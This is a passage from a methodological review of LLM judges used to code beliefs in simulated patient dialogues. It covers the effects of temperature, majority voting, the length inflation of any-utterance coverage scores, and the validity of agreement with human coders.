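*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a similar result for essay scores. The hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the main data collection. Twelve judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Eleven of them also scored 125 essays three times at temperature zero; the provider had withdrawn access to the twelfth. The temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge. But no judge's average score differed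 by more than 9 points between the two temperatures, while the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart.

Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in scores shows that repeated runs can help only a little here. Differences between repeats made up 7.8% of the total variance, while 16.7% came from some judges being stricter than others overall and 14.3% from judges disagreeing about particular essays. These figures imply that a single score from a randomly chosen judge would typically be about 98 points from the average of a large panel of such judges. Averaging three runs of that judge would reduce the distance to 92 points, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 88.

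The panel's average isn't necessarily right either. On three of four sets of English essays scored by two trained people, even the best judge was less accurate than one human rater was at matching the other. Sunkavalli therefore recommends repeated runs for stability and a sample of human-scored essays for accuracy. The judges had at most 100 tokens for each answer, too few to reason at length before scoring, so the study mainly tests temperature's direct effect on scores, not its effect on reasoning.

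*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) had five commercial models rate a company chatbot's answers ten times each at temperatures of 0 and 1. Average scores were similar at both temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 almost eliminated the variation between repeated scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and clearly reduced it for two GPT-4o models, but hardly changed it for two Claude models.

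In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, the judge's scores varied far more at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, but their correlation with the level of sycophancy the generator was told to produce stayed at about 0.88. This is a lenient test because the responses came from only three widely separated levels, and the correlation used the average of five scores per response, which removes much of the noise. The result doesn't show that a single run at temperature 1 would rank the responses equally well.

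### A different temperature for each construct

Even if temperature has little effect on average, it could make labels more accurate for some constructs and less accurate for others. Ober, Zhang and colleagues, in *Using LLMs to Identify Indicators of Persistence from Students’ Dialogues*, looked for this pattern in chats between 107 middle school students and simulated teachers and classmates. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini labelled more than 10,000 turns for persistence, self-efficacy, interest, perceived challenge and prior knowledge. Each model labelled them at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, then repeated the whole task about two months later.

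Temperature made little difference to repeatability overall. Kappa between the first and second runs ranged from 0.865 to 0.890 across the eight combinations of model and temperature. The most repeatable combination differed by construct: GPT-4o at temperature 0 for interest, GPT-4o at 1 for self-efficacy and persistence, and GPT-4o-mini at 0.3 for prior knowledge.

Ober and colleagues conclude that well-defined constructs need low temperatures while some others benefit from higher ones, but self-efficacy, the construct they consider best defined, was most repeatable at temperature 1. The differences between settings were also small, with kappa for self-efficacy ranging from 0.79 to 0.83. With eight similar results per construct, the best setting will often differ among the five constructs by chance.

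A more basic problem is that "best" here means most consistent with other model runs. Agreement with the two human coders was far lower, with kappa at most about 0.43 for any construct. Kappa was zero for prior knowledge because the coders never used that label, while every combination of model and temperature applied it to at least 1,485 turns.

The choice of model also mattered more than temperature. Depending on the temperature, GPT-4o labeled 1,174 to 1,251 turns as persistence, while GPT-4o-mini labeled 355 to 471. The coders disagreed about this construct too. One counted tentative statements beginning "I think…", while the other required explicit effort, such as "let me try again". The models tended to count questions to the simulated characters. Changing the temperature can't resolve these differences, so the codebook needs to specify which of these behaviors count as persistence.

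A researcher who wants to tune the temperature for each construct should therefore compare the settings on gold labels and then test the chosen one on different conversations. The gain will probably be too small to justify the effort, given how little accuracy changed in the other studies.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a judge has a probability p of labelling a particular cell correctly on any one run. If the runs are independent, a majority of five is correct with probability

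P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where the three terms cover exactly three, four and five correct labels. The effect depends on which side of 50% the judge starts from.

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Voting makes the judge's more probable label more likely to win, whether or not it is right. If half the difficult cells are in the first row and half in the last, a single run gets 60% of them right, a vote of five gets 63%, and a vote of eleven gets 62%. With more and more runs, accuracy falls towards 50%, because the vote approaches always being right on the first-row cells and always being wrong on the last-row cells. Adding votes can therefore reduce accuracy, even below that of a single run.

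For yes/no labels, the change in accuracy from one run to a vote over very many runs is

(1/M) · Σⱼ sⱼfⱼ

where M is the number of cells, fⱼ is the flip rate of cell j, and sⱼ is +1 if the majority label is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The gain can't be larger than the average flip rate, and it reaches that limit only if every unstable cell has the right majority. A researcher can measure the flip rate without any gold labels. If it averages 2%, voting can add at most two points of accuracy.

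Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 60 teacher interviews on four mathematical themes, either once or by a majority vote of ten runs at a temperature of 0.5. They tested an initial prompt and one they had refined against human labels, each with and without instructions to reason in steps.

| Prompt | Agreement with experts, one run | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Refined | 76% | 78% |
| Refined, with reasoning | 80% | 81% |
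| Initial | 69% | 66% |
| Initial, with reasoning | 63% | 65% |

Voting helped slightly in three cases and hurt slightly in one. With 240 scores per condition, a difference of two percentage points is about five scores, and Tang and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be chance. Refining the prompt raised agreement by 7 to 17 points, so it was much more worthwhile than voting.

Voting appeared to help most on one theme, covariance, where kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.49 with the refined prompt and no reasoning. Raw agreement on that theme rose only from 93% to 97%, a difference of about two of the 60 interviews. When nearly every interview gets the same score, a couple of changed labels can change kappa a lot.

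### Why repeated votes are not independent evidence

The table of majorities assumes that the judge has the same chance of being right on every cell in a row. A judge that is right on 80% of cells overall may not fit this assumption. If it has an 80% chance of being right on each cell, a majority vote of five runs raises its accuracy to 94%. If it is always right on 80 cells out of 100 and always wrong on the other 20, its accuracy stays at 80% however many votes are taken. The random draws are independent in both cases, but in the second every run misinterprets the same 20 cells.

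In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare 800 pairs of answers 20 times each. A single verdict matched the most common verdict for that pair at least 97% of the time. Using the most common verdict instead of a single one could therefore have changed the judge's accuracy by no more than about three percentage points.

A judge this stable can still be strongly biased. In another test, Feng and colleagues showed three judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory verdicts on 25% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. Some of these contradictions may be random, but a judge that favours whichever answer comes first can give the same verdict 20 times and then reverse it when the answers are swapped. Changing the temperature had little effect on how often the judges contradicted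 themselves.

A construct judge may depend on the order of the constructs or the wording of a definition, much as a judge choosing between two answers can depend on their order. If each run uses a different order or an equivalent wording, the vote also averages over those choices without requiring more runs. A label that changes with the order of the constructs then produces a split vote instead of a unanimous one.

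Votes from different models add more information than repeated runs of one model, because different models are less likely to share a misreading. In Lau's experiment, for example, the GPT and Gemini models rated one answer as highly relevant, while both Claude models scored it near zero. The Claude models interpreted the answer as describing the company's business tools, when the user had asked what the assistant itself could do. Ten runs of either Claude model would not have revealed that the question had another reading. Even so, the votes of models trained on similar text are not independent, and five such models may all mistake a remark about a neighbour's flu for a view of the patient's own risk.

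### Using split votes to find borderline utterances

A split vote tells a researcher where a human reader is most likely to be needed. If the judge gives its less probable label in a share f of runs, the chance of seeing both labels in k runs is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ − fᵏ

The neighbour remark has a flip rate f of about 27%, so five runs reveal the uncertainty through a split vote 79% of the time, and ten runs do so 96% of the time. For a cell with a flip rate of 5%, ten runs give a split vote only 40% of the time. The remark about feeling sick after the last jab has a flip rate of 0.03%, so its vote would almost always be unanimous.

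This only works if the runs can differ, so a researcher who wants the split should use a temperature such as 0.7 or 1 instead of zero.

If the researcher takes a majority vote across runs for each cell before applying the any-utterance rule, many splits leave coverage unchanged, so a person doesn't need to review every one. Suppose ten runs on the flu conversation split seven to three on susceptibility in the neighbour remark and six to four on benefits in the reply about the granddaughter. The first split decides whether coverage is 3/4 or 2/4, so a person should read that reply together with the doctor's question. The second split can wait because the patient's earlier statement that the jab works already covers benefits.

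The human reader should label the remark without seeing the vote, since a seven-to-three majority may sway the decision. If several splits turn on the same question, such as whether other people's illnesses count, adding a rule to the codebook and relabeling all the conversations is better than correcting the cells one at a time.

Tang and colleagues recommend using vote splits in this way, but they report agreement only for the final labels, so their results don't show how often the split votes were wrong. A researcher with gold labels can check by comparing the error rate in split cells with the rate in unanimous ones. If the rates are similar, the judge's mistakes are mostly stable across runs, and reviewing only the split cells will miss them. This is probably true of Ober and colleagues' models, which gave consistent labels across runs but agreed poorly with people. The reviewer therefore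 also needs a random sample of unanimous cells, including some labelled 0.

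## Whether one matching utterance shows that a construct is present

A single clear statement can show that a patient holds a belief, but a single label from an imperfect judge is much weaker evidence. It gets weaker as the conversation gets longer, because each reply is another chance for a false positive. If a judge wrongly finds an absent construct in only 2% of replies, it will count that construct as present in a 40-reply conversation more often than not. The any-utterance rule, which counts a construct as present if any one utterance matches, suits plain facts better than beliefs. Most of the alternatives fix one of its faults but leave others.

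### Content units and nuggets

Researchers who evaluate summaries have long used a similar rule. Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method in 2004. According to *QAPyramid* (2024), experts first split human-written summaries of a document into small pieces of information, called content units. Annotators then mark each unit as present or absent in a new summary.

The original method also gave each unit a weight, equal to the number of human summaries that contain it. According to *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018), a summary with k units scores roughly

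(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)/S

where the w's are the weights of its units and S is the sum of the k largest weights available. Suppose the units in the human summaries have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a new summary contains the first and third. It scores 6/(4 + 3) = 0.86. If its writer adds a remark that none of the human summaries contains, k rises to 3 and the added weight is zero, so the score falls to 6/(4 + 3 + 2) = 0.67. Padding therefore lowers a Pyramid score. It can't lower a coverage score, which divides by a fixed number of constructs however much the patient talks.

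*On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes a later version that drops the weights, as well as several attempts to automate the method. The equivalent units in question answering are nuggets, the facts that a good answer should contain. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) reports that assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology originally matched nuggets to answers by hand, and that the cost discouraged others from adopting the method. Language models can now do the matching while people decide what to look for. A researcher with a codebook and an LLM judge divides the work the same way, but has to look for beliefs as well as facts.

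### Current scores of this kind

In *BAGELS*, Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues (2025) use an LLM judge to compare every limitation a model generates for a scientific paper with every known limitation of that paper. Coverage is the share of known limitations that match at least one generated limitation, so it has the same form as C. They also calculate the reverse, the share of generated limitations that match at least one known limitation. On papers from a computational linguistics conference, GPT-4o mini covered 57.7% of the known limitations, but only 19.8% of the limitations it generated matched a known one. When they gave it relevant passages from other papers, these figures rose to 67.1% and 45.7%. They describe the output of models without such passages as overly verbose.

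The BAGELS judge checks whether two limitations have "similar topics or limitation", which is a low bar. In one case, the known limitation was that a method's gains might come from a more complex model instead of the method itself. The generated limitation was that the method could be complex to implement and understand. The judge and the human checker both accepted the match, although these are different criticisms. Three graduate students answered the same question for 200 pairs, and their kappas with the judge ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. This agreement shows that people and the judge apply the question in nearly the same way, but not that matching limitations make the same point.

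In the French exam simulator, Bonzi and colleagues have the judge read all the patient's utterances together and make one decision per checklist item. Information recall was already low when the simulated physician had half of the exam criteria, and it fell to 18% with a quarter of them. They report recall only for information, because they consider it "neither expected nor desirable" for a patient to disclose everything. They prompt the patient not to volunteer extra details, so a patient with 100% recall might well be ignoring its instructions.

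Bonzi and colleagues compared the judge with human evaluators on a yes/no checklist for the physician, which is similar to information recall, but not on information recall itself. On 67 recorded dialogues, the intraclass correlation between the judge's scores and the human evaluators' was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.85 for the exam stations that had only a patient and no documents to interpret.

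*Tree-of-Concerns* counts a known limitation as covered if at least one of a system's first K outputs matches it. It uses one-to-one matching only for precision, where each known limitation can match at most one output, so two near-identical outputs can't both count as correct. The judge's prompt is stricter than the one in BAGELS. The judge must decide whether two limitations point to the same weakness, and answer "False" if unsure. The full system reached 11.5% coverage with one output, 27.2% with five and 36.1% with ten. Its precision was 40.3%.

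Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, reject the yes/no decision, arguing that a mention may be too brief or superficial to count as real coverage. Their system interviews people about AI at work, using a guide with 48 subtopics. In tests with simulated interviewees, a judge compares the interview notes with the facts in each interviewee's profile and scores every subtopic from 1 to 5. A 5 means all the facts appear, a 3 means about half do, and a 2 means the general topic came up without the specifics. The any-utterance rule would count a subtopic as present whether it scored 2 or 5.

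The finer scale is harder to apply consistently. Three people each scored 100 sets of notes. All three gave the same score in 39% of cases, and their scores were within one point of each other in 82%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65, slightly below the conventional minimum of 0.67. The judge's scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.52 with the human scores.

### How length inflates coverage

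Suppose a conversation has N utterances and never expresses severity. If the judge has a false-accept rate of f per utterance and its errors are independent, it correctly rejects severity in all N utterances with probability (1 − f)ᴺ. The any-utterance rule therefore counts severity as present with probability

q = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

| Utterances | f = 0.5% | f = 2% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 11% | 26% |
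| 10 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 40 | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% | 99% |

If one matching reply is enough to count a construct as present, false accepts add up over a conversation, even at a rate of 2%, which would look excellent in a validation table. A judge that wrongly accepted an absent construct 10.4% of the time, as Zhu's did with the elements of short answers, would count that construct as present in 67% of ten-reply conversations.

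To see the effect on the score, let π be the share of target constructs that the text really expresses, and s the chance that the judge finds such a construct at least once. Expected coverage is then

E(C) = πs + (1 − π)q

Suppose four of eight target constructs are present and always found, so that π = 0.5 and s = 1. With f at 2%, expected coverage is 0.59 for ten utterances and 0.78 for forty, although true coverage is 0.50 in both cases. A generator that writes forty utterances will therefore look 19 points better than one that writes ten, without expressing any more of the constructs. A researcher who revises a generator's prompt to raise coverage may only be making the simulated patient talk more.

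Longer texts also tend to express more, so higher coverage in longer texts isn't always an error. The increase from 11.5% to 36.1% in *Tree-of-Concerns* presumably comes mostly from real matches, since a system can hardly name four or five limitations in one output. But some could come from false matches, and the coverage figures don't separate the two.

Bonzi and colleagues' judge makes only one decision per item, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. Length may still matter, because a longer transcript contains more material that the judge could mistake for the item. Studies of other judging tasks give some reason to expect this. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges compared pairs of responses in several languages. When human annotators called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. The tendency varied between models, and two small ones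 favoured longer responses slightly less than people did. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) reports that, on one set of questions, scores from LLM-based methods rose more steeply with answer length than scores from human raters did. Both studies concern answer quality, so they don't show how often a judge would report a belief that is absent from a long transcript.

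### When the errors are not independent

A judge may make several errors in one conversation for the same reason. For example, a patient who keeps talking about a neighbour's flu may trigger five false susceptibility labels, while another patient triggers none. The any-utterance rule counts those five labels once, so clustered errors inflate coverage less than the formula predicts.

Suppose one conversation in five includes such a patient, and the judge wrongly accepts susceptibility in 10% of that patient's replies and never in anyone else's. The average false-accept rate is still 2%, but an absent construct counts as present in 13% of ten-reply conversations and 20% of forty-reply ones, instead of 18% and 55%. The figure can't exceed 20% at any length, because the other four conversations in five produce no false accepts. If the judge always made the same decision about every reply in a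 conversation, the figure would stay at 2% for any length.

If conversations differ in their false-accept rate but the errors are otherwise independent, the formula with the average rate gives an upper limit on q. Errors can also be spread more evenly than chance would produce, for instance if a judge labels a whole conversation in one call and avoids using the same label twice. In that case q can exceed the formula's value, but it can't exceed Nf, which is 20% for ten replies and 80% for forty.

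Clustered false labels can also bias a comparison of generators. If one generator often writes about sick neighbours and the other doesn't, the false labels will be concentrated in the first generator's conversations. Its coverage will be too high even if both write the same number of replies.

Errors can also cluster across constructs. The judge might wrongly label a vague reply such as "Flu worries me" as expressing both susceptibility and severity. This clustering doesn't change expected coverage, because each construct's chance of a false label stays the same, but individual scores will vary more, since some conversations will gain two constructs by mistake and others none.

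### Missed constructs

The rule has the opposite effect on false rejections. If m of the N utterances express a construct and the judge has a false-reject rate of r, the judge misses all m of them with probability rᵐ. The construct counts as absent only if the judge also makes no false accept elsewhere, so

P(missed) = rᵐ(1 − f)ᴺ⁻ᵐ

If the judge wrongly rejects 20% of matching statements, and we ignore false accepts, the coverage score misses a construct 20% of the time when the patient expresses it once, 4% when they express it twice and 0.8% when they express it three times. A judge can therefore overlook many individual statements without lowering the coverage score much.

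False accepts lower the miss rate further, because a wrong label on one reply can hide a missed statement in another. If just one of a conversation's forty replies expresses severity, a judge with r = 20% and f = 2% will report severity as absent only 9% of the time. In more than half of the conversations where the judge misses the real statement, it wrongly labels at least one other reply as expressing severity. The coverage score is then correct, but no labelled reply expresses severity.

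For long texts, a strict judge is therefore usually better than a lenient one, which supports the instruction in *Tree-of-Concerns* to answer "False" when unsure. Suppose a stricter prompt lowers f from 2% to 0.5% but raises r from 10% to 30%. In a forty-reply conversation, the chance of counting an absent construct falls from 55% to 18%. The chance of missing a construct that the patient expresses three times rises only from about 0.05% to 2%, but for one expressed once it rises from about 5% to 25%. A strict judge is thus better suited to a researcher who expects patients to return to their beliefs than to one who expects each belief to come up once. A researcher who has measured both error rates can also correct the score for them.

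### Mentions, denials and quotations

Coverage can mislead even when the judge follows the codebook perfectly. Consider three ways in which a patient might touch on severity:

- "Flu can be nasty, I suppose. Anyway, what time do you close?"
- "Flu is nothing, just a cold with better publicity."
- "My wife says it could put me in hospital, but she worries about everything."

The first is a passing remark. It counts as much as a patient who spends five replies describing a terrible winter in hospital.

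The second expresses a belief that severity is low. The flu codebook counts beliefs in either direction, so a 1 is the right label, but it shows only that the patient has a view on severity, not that the patient thinks flu is serious. If the researcher asked the generator for a frightened patient, one who thinks flu is harmless, rarely catches it and sees no point in the jab could still get full coverage. In *NitiBench*, a benchmark of questions about Thai law, Akarajaradwong, Pothavorn and colleagues (2025) score contradiction separately from coverage, so an answer that reverses the correct one doesn't simply count as covering it. The flu researcher could likewise record each belief's direction as well as its presence, and compare that direction with the generator's prompt.

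The third remark reports the wife's belief. The patient seems to reject it, so the reply may still reveal something about the patient's own view, but the quoted words alone do not. The codebook defines severity as the patient's belief, and a judge that doesn't apply this definition will count the wife's belief instead. A careful rule in the codebook can determine how quotations are coded, but it can't preserve the difference between a passing remark and a sustained concern, because the matrix has no place to record it.

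A judge can also miss a construct that no single utterance expresses. Suppose a patient says "My neighbour had it last year" and, two replies later, "And he's twice as fit as I am." Together these suggest that the patient feels at risk, though the patient never says so. A judge that labels each reply separately may mark both as 0, while one that reads the whole conversation at once, as Bonzi and colleagues' does, is more likely to connect them.

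### Scores near the ceiling

Under the any-utterance rule, one matching utterance is enough to count a construct as present, and later matches don't change the score. Coverage therefore quickly reaches 100% in long conversations, and two generators with full coverage get the same score even if their patients talk very differently. With four constructs, the score has only five possible values, which makes ties even more common.

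Graded scores can hit a ceiling too. With simulated interviewees, SparkMe reached an average coverage of 0.977 out of 1, and three of the four rival systems scored between 0.89 and 0.93, including MimiTalk, which was about 0.07 behind SparkMe. In a later study with 70 workers, coverage ratings were 4.37 out of 5 for SparkMe and 3.14 for MimiTalk. The two comparisons don't measure quite the same thing, because the simulated interviewees answered from profiles that matched the interview guide, and real people's answers fit it less neatly. But they suggest that a small gap near the top of an automatic score can accompany a large gap in interviews with real people.

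Before labelling everything, a researcher can check whether a judge gives almost every text the same score. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) uses small models to rate whole counselling sessions from 1 to 5 on constructs such as empathy. Each candidate model first rates 30 pilot sessions, and the researchers reject it if the average standard deviation of its ratings per construct is below 0.35. This test needs no human labels, but it can't show that the ratings are right.

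### Vote first, then apply the rule

Repeated runs can reduce or increase the inflation, depending on when the researcher combines them. Suppose a construct is absent, and on each run the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly labelling any given utterance with it. The table shows how often the construct is counted as present after eleven runs.

| Method | 6 utterances | 40 utterances |
|---|---|---|
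| One run only | 26% | 87% |
| Count the construct if any run labels any utterance with it | 97% | almost 100% |
| Apply the any-utterance rule in each run, then take a majority of the runs | 4% | 99.9% |
| Take a majority for each utterance, then apply the any-utterance rule | under 0.01% | 0.02% |

Pooling every label from every run is the worst choice, because eleven runs over six replies give the judge 66 chances to make a mistake. A researcher might do this in the hope that later runs will catch what the first one missed.

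Majority voting on the final verdicts from repeated runs works only for short texts. In a forty-reply conversation, a typical run produces about two false labels, usually on different replies each time. Nearly every run therefore results in a verdict that the construct is present, and so does the majority vote, even though no single reply is labeled in more than a few runs. Voting on each utterance before applying the any-utterance rule removes these scattered false labels.

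Like any vote over repeated runs, this removes only random errors. It will usually keep the "yes" for the neighbour remark, so susceptibility will still count as present because of one borderline reply.

Voting by utterance can also miss a belief that is hinted at across several replies. If five replies each hint at severity and the judge labels each of them in 40% of runs, every vote is likely to be 0. A person reading all five together might well conclude that the patient thinks flu is serious. Where the researcher expects beliefs to emerge gradually, the vote counts are worth keeping because they distinguish five replies with four votes out of ten each from five with none.

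### When presence is the right target

For some items, one mention is enough. If a patient says "I'm allergic to penicillin" once in forty replies, the doctor has the information. A score that required three mentions would reward unnatural repetition. One mention is also enough for many facts on Bonzi and colleagues' checklist and for the content units in a summary.

The rule suits these items because they are concrete and independent. One utterance can convey a concrete item completely, and a judge can recognise it easily, which keeps f low. Mentioning one item doesn't amount to mentioning another, so each item found adds information and it makes sense to count them. Denials also cause less trouble, because "I have no allergies" is a complete answer as long as the checklist asks about allergies in general and not about a particular one.

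Part of this argument also applies to beliefs. "I catch everything that goes round the office" clearly expresses perceived susceptibility, and a patient who says it once may hold the belief as firmly as one who says it five times. The number of times a patient expresses a belief often depends more on what the doctor asks about than on what the patient thinks.

The judge has to infer a belief, so borderline cases are common and f is higher. Beliefs also overlap. "I get flu every year, so the jab would save me a week in bed" expresses susceptibility and benefits, and arguably severity. A patient could gain most of the score from one such sentence, which might summarise the patient's thinking well or might only show that the generator packed its instructions into a single reply. One matching utterance is therefore good evidence if it is explicit and someone has checked it, but poor evidence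 if it is the only label among forty and resembles the neighbour remark.

### Alternatives for the flu patient

The table shows several scores for the six replies. One column uses the judge's labels, and the other uses those of the trained coders, who reject the neighbour remark as evidence of susceptibility. The strength scores, out of 5, are invented: 4 for both benefits and barriers, 1 for severity, and, for susceptibility, 2 from the judge and 1 from the coders.

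| Score | Judge | Coders |
|---|---|---|
| Any-utterance rule | 75% | 50% |
| At least two replies per construct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of replies that express a construct, averaged over the four | 21% | 17% |
| Strength from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0–100% and averaged | 44% | 38% |
| One-to-one matching | 75% | 50% |
| Share of replies with at least one label | 67% | 50% |

Requiring two matching replies removes the error in this conversation, because susceptibility has only one label. It also reduces inflation in general. With f at 2%, the chance of counting an absent construct falls from 18% to 1.6% for ten replies and from 55% to 19% for forty. The chance still rises with length, and a patient who mentioned the neighbour twice could still produce the same error. The rule also excludes any belief the patient states only once, however clearly. That is a serious drawback in a conversation of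 six replies, so a minimum of two makes more sense for long texts.

The share of replies is less sensitive to the conversation's length, because an absent construct gets an average share of f whether there are ten replies or a thousand. But the share also depends on how much else the patient talks about. If the patient added six replies about parking, the share for benefits would drop from 33% to 17%, even though the patient's beliefs hadn't changed. The share measures how much of the conversation a construct takes up rather than whether the patient expresses it. Reporting the counts (one, zero, two and two for the judge's labels) takes little space and lets readers apply their own threshold.

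If the judge grades how strongly a construct is expressed, the disagreement over the neighbour remark shifts the score by six points instead of 25, because a weak hint no longer counts as a full expression. Graded scores also distinguish the passing remark about severity from the sustained fear. The drawback is that even people often differ by a point, as the agreement figures for SparkMe show. But a small error on a graded scale distorts the result less than a wrong yes or no, and averaging over constructs and conversations will cancel some of it. If the judge tends to give longer texts higher scores, averaging won't remove that bias.

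One-to-one matching makes no difference here. The third reply can be matched to benefits and the fourth to barriers, so the fifth, which expresses both, isn't needed. The neighbour remark is still matched to susceptibility, because the rule doesn't remove a wrong label from a reply that is matched to no other construct. One-to-one matching suits lists of limitations, where each output should make a separate point, better than conversation, where one reply can rightly express two beliefs.

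The last row is a form of precision, which helps reveal padding when reported next to coverage. A patient who reached 75% coverage with four labelled replies out of sixty would have a precision of only 7%. The BAGELS results show the same pattern. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 57.7%, but only 19.8% of its own output matched. Still, some digression is natural in a patient, and precision does not correct for a lenient judge. The false label on the neighbour remark raises both scores, coverage from 50% to 75% and precision from 50% to 67%.

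Anugraha and colleagues penalise long interviews in their overall score, which adds up coverage and any relevant new subtopics, then subtracts points for each question after the tenth. With their weights, each extra question deducts two-thirds of the points that one fully covered subtopic adds, so an interviewer that keeps asking questions for little return will see its overall score fall. The weights are a matter of judgement, and they expect other researchers to choose their own.

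The simplest remedy when comparing generators is to use texts of equal length. A researcher could ask both generators for the same number of replies, or score only the first ten from each. False accepts then inflate both scores by a similar amount, assuming that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both, but they still shrink real differences. If the judge never misses a construct, a true gap of D between two generators becomes D(1 − f)ᴺ on average. With f at 2%, a true gap of 25 points would appear as 20 points over ten replies and 11 over forty. Shorter texts therefore preserve more of the gap, as long as they give the patient enough room to express every belief.

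Systems with the same cap on list length can still produce lists of different lengths. *Tree-of-Concerns* compares its full system with a version that has one general critic instead of five specialised ones. Within ten outputs, the full system reaches 36.1% coverage and the reduced one 7.6%. But the reduced version's coverage is the same at five outputs as at ten, and its single line of debate can apparently produce no more than three claims. Much of the gap may therefore come from how many claims each version can make. With one output each, coverage is 11.5% and 2.6%, so the specialised critics still do better when both versions have the same number of attempts. Al Azher and colleagues report a coverage gain of 15.5% for a later system that merges the lists of several agents. List length may also explain some of that gain, since a longer list would raise coverage by itself.

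In a conversation, what the other speaker says has to match as well. Two simulated patients who each give ten replies aren't comparable if one patient's doctor asks about the danger of flu and the other's asks about parking. Giving both patients the same scripted questions solves this, but then the doctor can't follow up on what a patient says. Without a script, the researcher can at least record which constructs the doctor asked about and calculate coverage separately for those.

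## Whether agreement with human coders shows that the construct was measured

Agreement with trained coders shows that a judge gives the right labels on texts like those in the test. Pita objects that the judge may reach these labels through a cue that merely accompanies the construct. Published studies contain clear cases of this, but the most detailed proposal for ruling it out is still untested.

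### Right labels from the wrong cue

Suppose a researcher tests the judge that labels every mention of catching flu as susceptibility on 200 replies. Fifty mention catching flu, and in 46 the patient is talking about their own risk. Two other replies express susceptibility without mentioning flu, such as "If anyone coughs near me, I'm in bed by the weekend." The judge is right on 194 of the 200 replies, and its kappa with the coders is 0.92. The researcher then changes the generator's prompt. The patients in the new replies talk more about flu in general, and only 25 of the 50 mentions of catching flu are about their own risk. Kappa falls to 0.57, although the judge hasn't changed.

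Pita uses published cases to argue that real models take such shortcuts. In one, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on pairs in which the second sentence shared most of its words with the first but did not follow from it. Accuracy fell below 10%, where guessing would have given 50%. Those models date from 2019 and were far weaker than a current judge, so we can't infer from the figure how often a current judge would make this mistake. But the result shows that a model can score well on ordinary examples while relying on a shortcut.

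In a second case, closer to construct labelling, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. On ten of the 19 codes, the errors varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed. For low educational ambition, they created a difference between groups that was not in the interviews. A conventional classifier trained on the human coders' labels had biased errors on only one code, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the pattern. Agreement with the human coders was poor (the best model's mean F1 was 0.41), so a researcher would have had some warning. Still, anyone comparing simulated patients of different ages or backgrounds should check agreement within each group, because an average can hide errors that favour one group.

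In a third case, people and the model seem to have made the same mistake. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters score speed-dating transcripts for romantic attraction. The model's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of scores correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couple had exchanged contact details. The model and the raters both took negative wording as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

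### How grain calibration works

Pita's remedy, grain calibration, splits the judgement of susceptibility into component questions. The detection question establishes whether the relevant material is present (does the reply mention catching flu?). The distinction question rules out neighbouring constructs (does it concern the speaker's own chance?). Some constructs, including this one, also need an appraisal question about the speaker's attitude (does the reply express a view of how large that chance is?). The researcher keeps splitting questions until the model can answer each one from the words of the text.

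The judge's answers, each backed by a quotation, then go into a rule fitted to the coders' labels. If a weight in the rule makes no sense in theory, the researcher rewrites the question and fits the rule again. For a construct that is either present or absent, Pita suggests logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers and converts the total into a probability:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁·mention + b₂·own + b₃·view

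Each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table compares two invented rules. The first uses only the answer about the mention (b₀ = −2, b₁ = 4), while the second uses all three answers (b₀ = −5, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 3, b₃ = 3).

| Reply | Answers | Mention only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I get flu every winter." | 1, 1, 1 | 88% | 88% |
| "You can't catch flu from the jab." | 1, 0, 0 | 88% | 2% |
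| "I'd like to stay well this winter." | 0, 0, 0 | 12% | 1% |

Both rules may agree well with the coders, but the weights show that the first ignores two of the theory's three conditions.

Pita adds two diagnostics. The first compares how well the rule and an ordinary single-question prompt agree with the human coders. If the single-question prompt agrees much better, the judge may be using something that the components leave out. The second checks whether the answers to supposedly separate questions always vary together. If they do, this suggests that the researcher has divided the construct in the wrong places.

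### Whether grain calibration answers the objection

Grain calibration makes the final step visible, but nobody can inspect how the judge answers each smaller question. It might classify a reply as concerning the speaker's own chance whenever it contains the word "I". It would then sometimes give a wrong answer even though the required quotation was genuine, as with "I heard you can't catch flu from the jab." Pita's advice to keep splitting makes this error less likely. However, deciding whose risk a remark concerns often takes some inference, and an easier question may no longer test what the theory requires.

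The method still depends on human labels. If the coders respond to any mention of flu, the regression will put most of the weight on whether flu is mentioned. The comparison with theory should expose this, but the researcher then has to decide whether the coders, the questions or the theory is wrong. Pita hypothesizes that such a conflict could count as evidence against the coders if the components have independent support.

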